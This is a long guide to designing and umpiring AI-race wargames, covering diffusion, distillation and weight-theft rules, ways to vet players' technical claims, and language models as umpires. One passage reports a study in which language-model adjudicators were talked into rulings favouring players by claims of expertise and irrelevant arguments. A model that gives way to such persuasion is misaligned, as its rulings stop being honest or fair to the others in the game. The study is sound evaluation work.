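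The designer should first discard runs that contradict the briefing. Lifland and colleagues did something similar in November, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Among runs with a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May pushed the date back, because it implied slower growth. The facts in a game's briefing can therefore change its pace considerably, even when the designer meant them only as background.

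### What players can't see or change

Players can't see many of the inputs that matter most. A player who runs a company and doubles its compute may gain very little because the hidden draw makes ideas hard to find. Real executives face the same uncertainty, but their staff can tell them what recent experiments found. The umpire can give each team a short adviser's report every turn, with a range for the next result and the main reason for the last one. Without this report, players can't tell whether a poor result came from a bad decision or from a setting they didn't know about.

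Other actions have no corresponding variable. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, so a company that buys a valuable archive gains nothing in the model. It also leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and chip production. Lifland thought Anthropic's 14-day wait was worthwhile partly as practice, and recommended a pause partly to signal seriousness to China. The model includes neither benefit. A better simulation would therefore only partly satisfy the player who wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, because somebody would still have to decide how each strategy changes the inputs.

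A takeoff model predicts when a powerful system arrives but not whether it is safe, which for many games is the largest omission. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers' choices change the risk of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to put this into a game. In its model, which runs in a web browser, a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers it to 51 per cent. If it starts at 25 per cent, the same policy lowers it to 14 per cent. An umpire could use these figures as targets for a safety roll, but the designer would still have to choose the starting risk.

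Players may also trust the numbers too much. The AI Futures Project warns that nobody should trust its model completely and that many parameter values are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast was about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. Players representing AI companies may instead suspect that the model is biased towards one side, because the group campaigns for a pause.

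Announcing a result as "month 24.2" makes these problems worse. The umpire can give a range instead, and should be free to overrule the model when a player has found something it leaves out. When overruling it, the umpire should write down the model's result, the changed result and the reason, so players can argue about the change in the debrief.

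## How rivals catch up

The AI Futures Model simulates the leading company, so an umpire who uses it still has to decide when the other teams get what the leader has. Those teams might read published work, hire the leader's staff, steal its system or methods, train on its system's outputs, download a model it released, or make the same discovery themselves.

### A rule for the gap

Some diffusion happens whatever the players do, because researchers talk, change jobs and read one another's papers. An umpire can cover this with a single rule. The gap between two teams, in months of ordinary progress, shrinks by a fixed share s each turn and grows by the difference in what the teams achieved on their own:

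new gap = (1 − s) × old gap + (leader's own progress − rival's own progress)

Suppose the share s is 30 per cent, the leader gains four months a turn and the rival gains three. If they start level, the gap is one month after the first turn, 1.7 after the second and 2.2 after the third. It settles at 3.3 months, where the 30 per cent the rival recovers each turn equals the one month it loses. In general, the gap settles at the difference in progress per turn divided by s.

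If AI then speeds up the leader's research to ten months of progress a turn while the rival still gains three, the gap grows toward 23 months. It reaches 9.3 months after one turn, 13.5 after two and 18.5 after four.

This assumes that the rival absorbs more as it falls further behind. At 23 months, it would have to absorb seven months of the leader's progress every turn on top of making three of its own, which may be impossible if each advance needs a new training run. If the rival can absorb at most three months a turn, the gap keeps growing, eventually by four months every turn. A leader may also become more secretive, and if that cuts the share to 10 per cent, the gap grows towards 70 months. The umpire should therefore lower the share when a leader stops publishing and releasing models.

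### Papers, recruits and repeated discoveries

Publishing a method should help every other team but not give them a finished system. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete, points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it. A company that had to work out the details first would need longer. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

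An umpire could give teams two extra dice on any project whose method somebody has published, then make them wait a turn for the trained model. Even an announcement without details is useful to rivals, because they learn that the result is achievable. In a game where some projects are secretly impossible, rivals should learn from the announcement that this one is possible, but get no extra dice.

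Poaching moves a research unit from one team to another. Recruits also know what their old employer tried, so the new team could roll one extra die, once, on a project the old team has completed. But hiring often helps the leader more than its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If teams bid for recruits with in-game money, the richest company will usually win.

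To model independent discovery, the umpire can roll for each rival every turn after the first team succeeds. As with first discoveries, the designer should set the odds for the whole field and then divide them among the rivals. These rolls suit a technology tree, but on a research track that already uses the gap rule, they would count the same diffusion twice.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A company can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale and significantly shortening their own development times. They say one of the six, Moonshot, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in early June and K3 by 18 July.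 If the accusation is true, Moonshot collected and used the data within six weeks, so distillation can work within a three-month turn.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because they came out in August and September 2025. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture, and that its next model, K3.1 Pro, improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is all copying, but it doesn't show how much copying contributed, since Moonshot could have collected data earlier or got past the defences.

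Epoch AI takes a middle position, arguing from what it calls patchy evidence that distillation could be worth several times a company's compute, but probably not ten times. To turn this into a rule, a designer could assume that research is proportional to the square root of talent times compute. A rival with as much talent as the leader and a tenth of its compute then does 32 per cent as much research. If distillation triples the rival's effective compute, it does 55 per cent as much. If the leader gains three months a turn and the rival also closes 30 per cent of the gap each turn, the gap settles at 4.5 months with distillation instead of 6.8 without it.

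A rival can only copy a system it can use, so the umpire should not let distillation take a team past the leader's public model. The leader can keep its best system private, but it then gives up the income it would have earned from customers. Small copies are worse than the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 per cent on a mathematics competition, while the smallest model trained on its outputs scored 29 per cent.

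### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. When a team releases its weights, every other team and all non-player actors get the model immediately, and the team can't undo the release. AISI therefore describes releasing the weights of a dangerous model as an irreversible risk. It treats the delay before open models match closed ones as time for defenders to prepare.

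An umpire can show this delay on the game's calendar. When the first team builds a system that can run a cyberattack from start to finish, the umpire places a marker two turns ahead to show when an open model will be able to do the same. Governments that spend those turns repairing their networks suffer less when the game reaches the marker. With three-month turns, this gives a delay of six months, which is reasonable for cyberattack. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in this field, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

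### What a thief gets

Stealing weights gives a team the leader's model at once, but not the ability to build the next one. The team still lacks the training data, the code, the record of failed experiments and the staff who know why the design works. The umpire therefore needs separate numbers for the level of the best system each team can run and the best it can build. Stealing weights raises the first number to the victim's level, while stealing methods raises the second but gives the thief no new system until it completes a training run.

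Suppose the leader is at 30 points on both measures and its rival is at 24. If the rival steals the weights, it can run a level 30 system but still build only a level 24 one. If its own research then advances at an ordinary pace of four points a turn, it can build a level 32 system after two turns and no longer needs the stolen one. The theft therefore saves it less than two turns.

A stolen system helps a rival far more if it can do AI research. The table starts with a 3.3-month gap and a 30 per cent share. The leader's AI researchers give it ten months of progress a turn, while the rival makes three months. At the end of the third turn, the rival may steal the AI researchers. If it runs them on as many chips as the leader has, it also gains ten months a turn. If it has twice as many chips, it gains 14 months a turn under the square-root rule.

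| End of turn | No theft | Theft, equal chips | Theft, twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 months | 9.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 2 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21.0 | 5.7 | Rival leads by 3.4 |

A thief with as many chips as the leader catches up but doesn't overtake it. With half the leader's chips, the thief ends up about ten months behind, so chip controls still matter after a theft. The table overstates the thief's progress because it assumes that the stolen system stays as useful as the leader's newest one. A designer could reduce the benefit of the stolen system each turn until the thief steals again or builds something better.

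### Theft and simultaneous arrival in play

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often realised near the end of the game that their earlier successes might not matter because they had not secured their systems. Late in the game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which made theft attractive and feasible. Theft sometimes succeeded even when companies and governments had pooled their cyber power for defence.

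Several teams often reached the final level together. One reason was that a theft could succeed while the facilitator was resolving the last turn, suddenly giving two alliances the most advanced AI. It also happened after somebody made a crucial breakthrough public, whether a team had made the breakthrough or the facilitator had introduced it as an independent discovery.

The facilitators therefore caused some of the ties. The length of the turns probably caused others, since two companies seven months apart will often finish in the same two-year turn. So the ties are weak evidence that real companies would finish together. An umpire who wants to preserve the leader's advantage can announce that the leader finished seven months earlier and ask what it did with the time.

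Companies that nobody is playing can also catch up, which players tend to forget when they negotiate a pause. In one online game, the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent agreed to stop most research on AI capabilities. The facilitator then pointed out that non-player companies such as OpenAI would continue. Alphabet and Tencent tried to persuade these companies to stop, but some carried on. Alphabet's player later broke the agreement, partly for fear that one of them would reach AGI first. China responded by attacking Alphabet's headquarters. Alphabet then attempted AGI with the one research unit it had left, and failed.

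Under the gap rule, such a treaty gains little time. If the leader stops and a non-player company four months behind keeps gaining three months a turn, that company overtakes the leader within one turn. A company seven months behind takes two turns. The umpire should tell players this when they draft the treaty, because a real government would know which companies had not signed.

Signatories to an agreement may also cheat. In some games, facilitators secretly asked each party whether it would comply and told it how easy cheating would be, given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity defected. An umpire can similarly roll dice to decide whether non-player signatories comply, with better odds of compliance under stricter inspection.

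### The gap between real laboratories

The designer can start from measured gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Open models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026.

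The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap rose to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was still the best open model, but the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap between released models grows daily and drops at each release, so an umpire who updates it only once a turn should use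 an average.

A designer can calculate the share for the gap rule by dividing the difference in the teams' own progress per turn by the measured gap. If the leader gains three months a turn and the rival would gain 1.5 alone, the share is 38 per cent for a stable four-month gap and 21 per cent for a seven-month gap. Nobody knows what the rival would have achieved alone, so 30 per cent is a reasonable choice rather than a measurement. Any distillation that took place has already narrowed the real gaps, so a designer who sets the share this way should not also give teams a distillation bonus.

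### When benchmarks measure the wrong gap

Companies that release open models may tune them for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The measured gap also depends on the choice of index. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, at its launch in October, the model beat every closed system except Claude Opus 5.5 on one index.

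These comparisons also leave out systems that companies keep to themselves. If the leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival three months behind the public version is six months behind the internal one. In a game about AI research, the umpire should measure the gap from the internal system, since that is the one doing the research.

The gap in a particular field may matter more than the overall gap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But in October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber abilities, which is within Amodei's range. A model that far behind can still be dangerous.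 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the leading open model for cyber tasks, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

A gap measured in calendar time can hide an acceleration. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level from how long the rival will take to reach the leader's. Benchmark comparisons usually measure the first. Suppose the leader is 23 months of ordinary progress ahead and makes ten months of such progress in each three-month turn. It was at the rival's level only seven months ago, which is also the average measured gap between China and the United States since 2023. But if the leader stopped all diffusion, the rival would need 23 months to reach the leader's present level, because it makes only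 three months of progress a turn.

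## Expert umpires and claims the rules do not cover

Rules for research, compute and diffusion cover only the moves the designer expected. Players invented products and organisations "around" the 2019 research system of Avin and colleagues. No table gives odds for such moves, so an expert umpire has to judge them.

The ruling then depends heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how AI, companies and governments work, which Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". If a player wants to run a powerful model on ordinary phones, for example, the facilitator thinks of the closest real precedent, adjusts for what is different in the game, and works out what would follow. At the end of each session, players could record disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. This comes too late to change a ruling, but it can correct the facilitator's beliefs before the next game.

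Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices were very poor at predicting the decisions people made in real conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted with one another were much more accurate. An umpire should therefore rule on whether a new technology works, but let the players decide how governments and rivals respond to it.

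### Where the claims come from

The format encourages some claims that the rules do not cover. Avin and colleagues ask participants to "flesh out" the game world with details, and a detail can easily become a new capability. Players who work in AI may also know of techniques that the designer has never heard of or that appeared after the designer wrote the rules.

Teams make other claims out of need. A team that has just lost its chip supply, for example, has a strong incentive to claim it has discovered a training method that uses very few chips. Umpires tend to be suspicious of such timing, but shortages do push real laboratories to look for more efficient methods. It is fair to let the team start looking for one when the blockade begins, but not to let it have found one already.

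### Rulings made in a hurry

An umpire who has to rule immediately on a surprising move can miss an obvious question. This happened in the online session of Intelligence Rising in which Alphabet broke a treaty against capabilities research. China was close to a decisive advantage in cyber power, so the American players had agreed to overlook Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet's player instead openly researched human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI.

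The player had wanted to keep the work secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. When this came up, Alphabet had already committed its talent, and the facilitator thought it was too late to make the move secret. China attacked Alphabet almost at once. One of the American players had used both of the team's actions and spent the last two minutes of the turn unable to think of a response. The American player realised afterwards that they could have announced an invasion of Alphabet and let the facilitator decide whether that was legal.

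The facilitator wrote later that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project secret, since its cyber capability was higher than the American government's. An opposed dice roll should have settled the question, but the move had caught the facilitator off guard. The player's confusion about the rules should not have decided it, because a real chief executive would know how to run a confidential project. The facilitator could have asked, "Do you want to do this in secret?" before calling for the roll. Secrecy might have led to a very different outcome, because China was responding to research it could see. The facilitator still called it the most interesting and entertaining game they had run since moving online, so a doubtful ruling does not necessarily spoil a session.

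Players made similar complaints about exercises in 2026, including the one who found both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise limited by hurried rulings. In The Endgame, which had no resource limits, the three players representing the public launched some kind of coup against the US government, and the game never resolved it. Some players were also unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing AI models. These are two people's accounts, but the time pressure can be estimated. About 40 players in teams of three make about 13 teams. If each team takes one action per round and the umpire spends two minutes on each ruling, the rulings take 26 minutes per round. The whole game had three rounds and lasted about an hour and a half.

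### A procedure for vetting claims

No umpire can examine every action closely at that speed. The umpire should save the full procedure for claims that would change the balance between teams or decide the ending, and rule on everything else quickly. Research takes time anyway, so a player can submit a major claim in writing, and a second umpire can examine it while play continues and give a ruling at the start of the next turn.

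1. Restate the claim as a capability that somebody could test. "We have revolutionised training" might become "we can train a model as good as our current one with a tenth of the compute". The player should agree to the wording before the umpire goes any further.
2. Check whether the team has the earlier technologies, compute, staff and time that the advance would need. If something is missing, tell the player what it is, so that getting it becomes a goal.
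3. Ask the player how the advance works, in two or three sentences. Then ask somebody else for the strongest objection. A rival will be motivated to find one, but if the project is secret, the objection has to come from a second umpire.
4. Write down what is true separately from what each team believes. A player who only wants to frighten a rival or impress investors doesn't need a technical ruling, because a bluff can work even if the technology doesn't.
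5. Set the odds and the cost before anybody rolls.
6. Decide what a partial success would give the team.
7. Record the ruling, the reasons and the main assumptions, and apply the same terms to the next similar claim.

The last step prevents what wargamers call the hand wave, which Epstein describes as game events that break the rules because umpires have lost track of their own assumptions. Epstein also repeats a rule of thumb that players will accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, but found no published source for it. A written reason makes players more likely to understand.

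### Example: a tenfold cut in training compute

Suppose a blockade has stopped chip deliveries in a game with three-month turns. A company with three research units and 20 compute tokens announces a training method that needs a tenth of the compute.

The umpire first asks which work the method makes more efficient. The player says it is the final training of a new model, which uses two of the company's 20 tokens. Most of the rest serve customers or run experiments, which the method doesn't help. Training the same model again would therefore free only 1.8 tokens, or 9 per cent of the company's compute. The company would gain more by using the same two tokens to train a model with ten times the effective compute. The player and umpire agree on the claim: "By the end of next turn, we can match our current model with a tenth of the compute."

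The umpire then considers how long this gain would ordinarily take. If training efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain takes about 25 months. If it grows tenfold every year, which is one of the higher published estimates, the gain takes 12 months. The claim therefore describes one or two years of progress in a single turn, which is fast but not absurd. The company also has to test the method in a large training run, because some methods work much better at one scale than another. The umpire requires the company to commit two research units and three of the tokens now running experiments, all for one turn.

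An umpire can rule out a claim if the mechanism the player describes could not produce the claimed gain. For example, engineers rewriting code that already uses the chips at 50 per cent efficiency could at most double its speed. This player says instead that the company's AI researchers have learned to pick out the most useful tenth of the training data. A second umpire objects that every rival has had a reason to try this, and that a tenth of the data may be enough for a small model but not for a large one.

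Three umpires put the chance of a tenfold gain in efficiency at 2, 5 and 20 per cent, and they settle on 5. They add a 10 per cent chance that the method only doubles efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain is worth about 25 months of progress and a doubling about 7.6 months. On average, the attempt is worth 5 per cent of 25 months plus 10 per cent of 7.6 months, or two months. If three research units normally produce three months of progress in a turn, the two units on this project would otherwise have produced two months, so the gamble is fair. With a 30 per cent chance of doubling efficiency, the attempt would be worth 3.5 months, and every company would soon give up ordinary research to make claims like this one.

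The umpire rolls percentile dice in secret and gets 12. A roll of 1 to 5 would have meant a tenfold gain, and 6 to 15 means a doubling. The company learns the result next turn, but the player can still tell investors that the gain was tenfold. Rivals who want to know the truth can spy, hire one of the researchers or demand a demonstration.

Finally, the umpire writes down the terms and limits each team to one such attempt per game. If four teams each tried in all six turns, the chance of at least one tenfold gain would be 71 per cent, and the limit reduces it to 19 per cent.

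### Pooling the umpires' estimates

The three umpires chose 5 per cent because it was the median, the middle estimate. The mean of 2, 5 and 20 is 9 per cent. A third method is to average the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

- 2 per cent is 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204
- 5 per cent is 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526
- 20 per cent is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, which is 0.0645. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.0645/1.0645, or about 6 per cent.

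The methods differ most in how much one extreme umpire can change the result.

| Three estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 20% | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| 2%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 20% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| 0%, 5%, 20% | 5% | 8% | 0% |

An enthusiast can greatly raise the mean of the umpires' estimates, while a sceptic can greatly lower the geometric mean, which becomes zero if anyone answers zero. If umpires use the geometric mean, they should agree on a minimum estimate, such as 1 per cent. The median is safest for a small group. According to Epstein, the wargamer Tom Mouat recommends it for groups of fewer than about 20 people because it reduces the effect of outliers.

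In Mouat's method, everybody estimates independently and all reveal their answers at once, so nobody can follow the most senior person. His cards run from 10 to 90 per cent, which is too coarse for claims like this one, so umpires can write their numbers on paper instead. The umpires with the highest and lowest estimates should then explain their reasoning, and everybody can estimate again. If the umpire who said 20 per cent has read about a successful small trial, the others should know that before they settle on 5 per cent.

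The choice of method makes little difference for a single roll, but it matters more if a team can try again every turn. Over six turns, a 5 per cent chance per turn gives a 26 per cent chance of success, 6 per cent gives 31 per cent, and 9 per cent gives 43 per cent. If the umpires disagree about whether the idea can work at all, they can secretly draw one of the three estimates and use it for the whole game, as with the fast and slow worlds. The chance of success over six turns is then 37 per cent, and most of it comes from games in which they drew the 20 per cent estimate.

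Nobody appears to have tested which method gives the most accurate rulings on technical claims in a game, so the case for the median rests on arithmetic and wargamers' experience. No method corrects a mistake that all the umpires share, such as experts' general tendency to underestimate recent AI progress.

### Language models as umpires

Few organisers can find three experts for an afternoon, so a language model is an obvious substitute. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of language models in open-ended wargames, where players can propose almost anything in ordinary language. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, an early system of this kind. AI, people or both can run every stage of its games.

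*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article by Snow Globe's developers in the CIA's journal, argues that an AI umpire has to invent unplanned outcomes that make sense in the game. They call this "hallucination with purpose". It helps when a game needs a plausible newspaper report or a foreign minister's reply, but it is a weakness when the umpire has to decide whether a training method works, because the player's proposal is itself a plausible invention.

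The article has little evidence on how well AI umpires rule. Its main game, in April 2025, had six human players and mostly tested AI assistants. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but that is only an impression. In other tests, the small model Mistral 7B often favoured diplomatic negotiation even when this did not fit the character it was playing. An umpire with the same habit would make crises look easier to settle.

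*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether players can talk an AI umpire into a favourable ruling. The researchers tested 22 language models on a horror role-playing game. Each model read an accurate description of a scene and a player's statement, then decided whether the action needed a die roll. Experienced players had checked the correct answers. The same action appeared in four versions: a plain statement, a claim to be an expert, an argument that sounded logical but was irrelevant ("Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty"), and a description that played down the risk.

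The models ruled wrongly on 3.6 per cent of the plain statements, 6.8 per cent of the attempts to play down the risk, 9.6 per cent of the claims of expertise and 17 per cent of the irrelevant arguments. Almost all the mistakes helped the player. On average, the models let an action succeed without a necessary roll 9.3 per cent of the time, but demanded an unnecessary roll less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

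The models varied widely, and newer ones were not always better. GPT-5.4 got 43 per cent of the irrelevant arguments wrong, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5 and 3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Organisers should therefore test the model they plan to use before a session. Climbing a wall is much simpler than training an AI system, which makes the result more worrying for AI games, where a technical argument is often partly relevant and harder to dismiss. However, companies have released stronger models since the study. Chen and colleagues also did not test human umpires on the same statements, so people may be just as easy to persuade.

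A panel of AI models does not solve the problem. One arrangement in Epstein's experiment used the median of four models from different developers. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only eight because most changes cancelled out. An organiser who checked only the overall success rate would have noticed almost no difference. Removing one model from the panel changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes, so no single model dominated.

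The panel also didn't help find doubtful rulings. Epstein expected the four models to disagree most on the cases where the panel departed from the rulebook, but found almost no correlation (0.02). The models could answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and their lowest stated confidence was 56 per cent. A human umpire who sees four confident answers therefore can't tell which one needs a second look.

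The US Army War College uses a language model in a more limited role. War Room (2026), the college's online journal, describes seminars in which students submitted a written plan of 5 to 10 pages each turn. Faculty members discussed the moves among themselves and used a language model to expand their conclusions. One of them immediately briefed the students on the main results, and a detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later. This saves writing time and keeps responsibility for the ruling with people who can explain it. An AI game could use a model in the same way, and also have it look up precedents and draft the strongest objection to a claim.

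### Absurd claims and fluent players

When the rules do not cover a claim, an umpire may reject a real possibility because it sounds absurd, or accept nonsense because the player explains it well. On the first mistake, Avin and colleagues cite an old finding that readers tended to reject predictions that differed from their own, though they would accept the same events once they had happened.

Cryptography is a recent example. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* notes that in earlier tests, language models had seemed unable to match people in this heavily mathematical field. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two new attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version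 of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and was 200 to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier attack by people.

At the start of 2026, an umpire might well have refused a player's claim that AI would soon outdo human codebreakers, and by August that refusal would have looked foolish. But a player who claimed to have broken the encryption that protects banks would also have been wrong, because neither attack affected any system in use. The best ruling would have been a partial success, in which the AI finds new attacks on weakened or experimental systems and leaves everybody unsure what it will find next.

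These successes show that zero is usually the wrong estimate for a claim that breaks no known limit. They don't show that umpires should accept most surprising claims, because people remember the improbable advances that happened and forget the far larger number that didn't. A chance of 2 or 5 per cent leaves room for surprise and does little harm if the claim is nonsense. But small chances add up over many claims, so every attempt should use up research units or compute that the team could have put into something else.

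Fluent players are harder to deal with because the umpire needs to hear their explanation but can be misled by it. One umpire can talk to the player and write a short, neutral version of the claim, the mechanism and the objection. The others then set the odds from that version without hearing the player. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest this would help, at least with AI umpires, which made far fewer mistakes on plain statements. The short version loses some detail, so the other umpires should be able to send back questions.

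The opposite problem is a player with a reasonable goal and no technical vocabulary. Someone playing a president may want "a way to check that China isn't training a secret model" but have no idea how that might work. A real president would have advisers, so the umpire can offer two or three possible methods, with the resources each would take and its odds of success, and let the player choose. Technical knowledge then still helps a player think of good ideas, but is no longer required.

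### Believing a claim without seeing the proof

A team with a real breakthrough often wants others to believe in it without learning how it works. How easily it can do this depends on the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the attack on HAWK was extremely easy to verify. The attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anybody with the code could check that it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up and harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help in such cases, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem matches the claim.

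In a game, a team that can break a code can prove it without revealing its method by decrypting a message chosen by a rival. A team with a training method that uses less compute would find its claim harder to prove. It could train a model while inspectors count the chips, but the inspectors would have to be sure that no other chips were helping and that the new model was as good as the older one.

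On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies persuaded others of the discovery without naming the algorithms, describing their methods or giving the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

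Outsiders had several reasons to believe them. Two competing companies had found weaknesses separately. Both had told the US government, which had already issued a warning on 2 December. The next day, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies were also acting as if it were true. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years but were now aiming for the first half of 2027.

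But the confirmations were not fully independent. The British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and its officer did not describe how anyone had checked it. The secrecy also caused confusion. Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards two days before the American warning, and the warning left it unclear whether the two were connected, so the British officer had to explain that they were not.

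An umpire can make it a rule that a team with a secret advance may show it to one other team, such as a government. The umpire then privately tells that team whether the advance is real. The government can vouch for it in public, stay silent or lie. Everybody else has to decide how far to trust the government, and can look for other signs, such as a second team getting the same result or a company spending its own money as though the claim were true. The umpire should announce only what the teams choose to reveal, even if some players then confuse two different discoveries.

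Teams that believe a claim may still respond to it differently. The British agency accepted the discovery as valid but kept its existing timetable, which sets the end of 2030 as the deadline for moving the highest-priority systems to the new cryptography.

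## Cyber, space and new weapons in military wargames

Military umpires often have to rule on weapons that nobody at the table can fully describe. Some have never been used in combat, some are classified, and some work only until the enemy learns about them.

### Unproven, secret and short-lived weapons

When a weapon has no combat record, the umpire can often work out how large its effect must be to matter, instead of estimating the exact effect. Suppose a team uses a new jammer to delay an enemy landing, and the team's reinforcements need two more days to arrive. A delay of six hours or a day makes no difference, because the landing still comes first. The umpire only has to judge the chance of a delay longer than two days.

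If an umpire uses a classified weapon's true success rate in a wargame, players can infer that rate from the results. Suppose players think the weapon is equally likely to work 50 per cent or 90 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 90 per cent and the weapon works three times in a row, players can be 85 per cent confident that 90 per cent is the right figure.

The simplest remedy is to keep secret weapons out of the game. In April 2026, the US Air Force held AFD35, a three-day game about war in 2035. The LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargame* told participants that all play would be unclassified and all scenarios fictitious. The center, which writes Air Force doctrine, explained in *AFD35 Wargaming* (2026) that this would let more experts from universities and industry take part. The drawback is that the findings then apply to the fictitious weapon. If a sponsor needs findings about the real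 weapon, specialists with security clearance can keep its figures in another room and send back only the result.

A weapon that stops working once the enemy knows about it gives its owner a reason to wait. Suppose a team has a secret way into an enemy network, and a routine update has a 20 per cent chance of closing it each turn. The chance that it still works after three turns is 51 per cent, so waiting that long makes sense only if the later target is worth about twice as much as the present one. The umpire should roll for the update in secret, so that the team learns the result only when it tries to attack.

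Such a weapon loses its value gradually once used, because defenders need time to repair their systems. If 40 networks have the same flaw, the umpire might let defenders repair half of the vulnerable networks each turn, which leaves 20, then 10, then five. Other teams can also attack the networks that haven't been repaired.

### Four rulings on a cyberattack

RAND's *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009) reports a warning from Martin Libicki, lead author of a study for the Air Force, that the lessons of traditional warfare do not apply to attacks on computer networks. Government Technology quotes him explaining that means and ends cannot be "calibrated to one another". An artillery officer can estimate how many shells will destroy a bridge, but nobody has a similar figure for a network. An umpire can make this more manageable by ruling separately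 on access, effect, duration and discovery.

Access is whether the team has got into the network. It usually takes preparation, so a per-turn hazard suits it well. If the chance of gaining access is 30 per cent each turn, a team that starts three turns before it needs access has a 66 per cent chance of getting it in time, compared with 30 per cent for a team that waits until the last turn.

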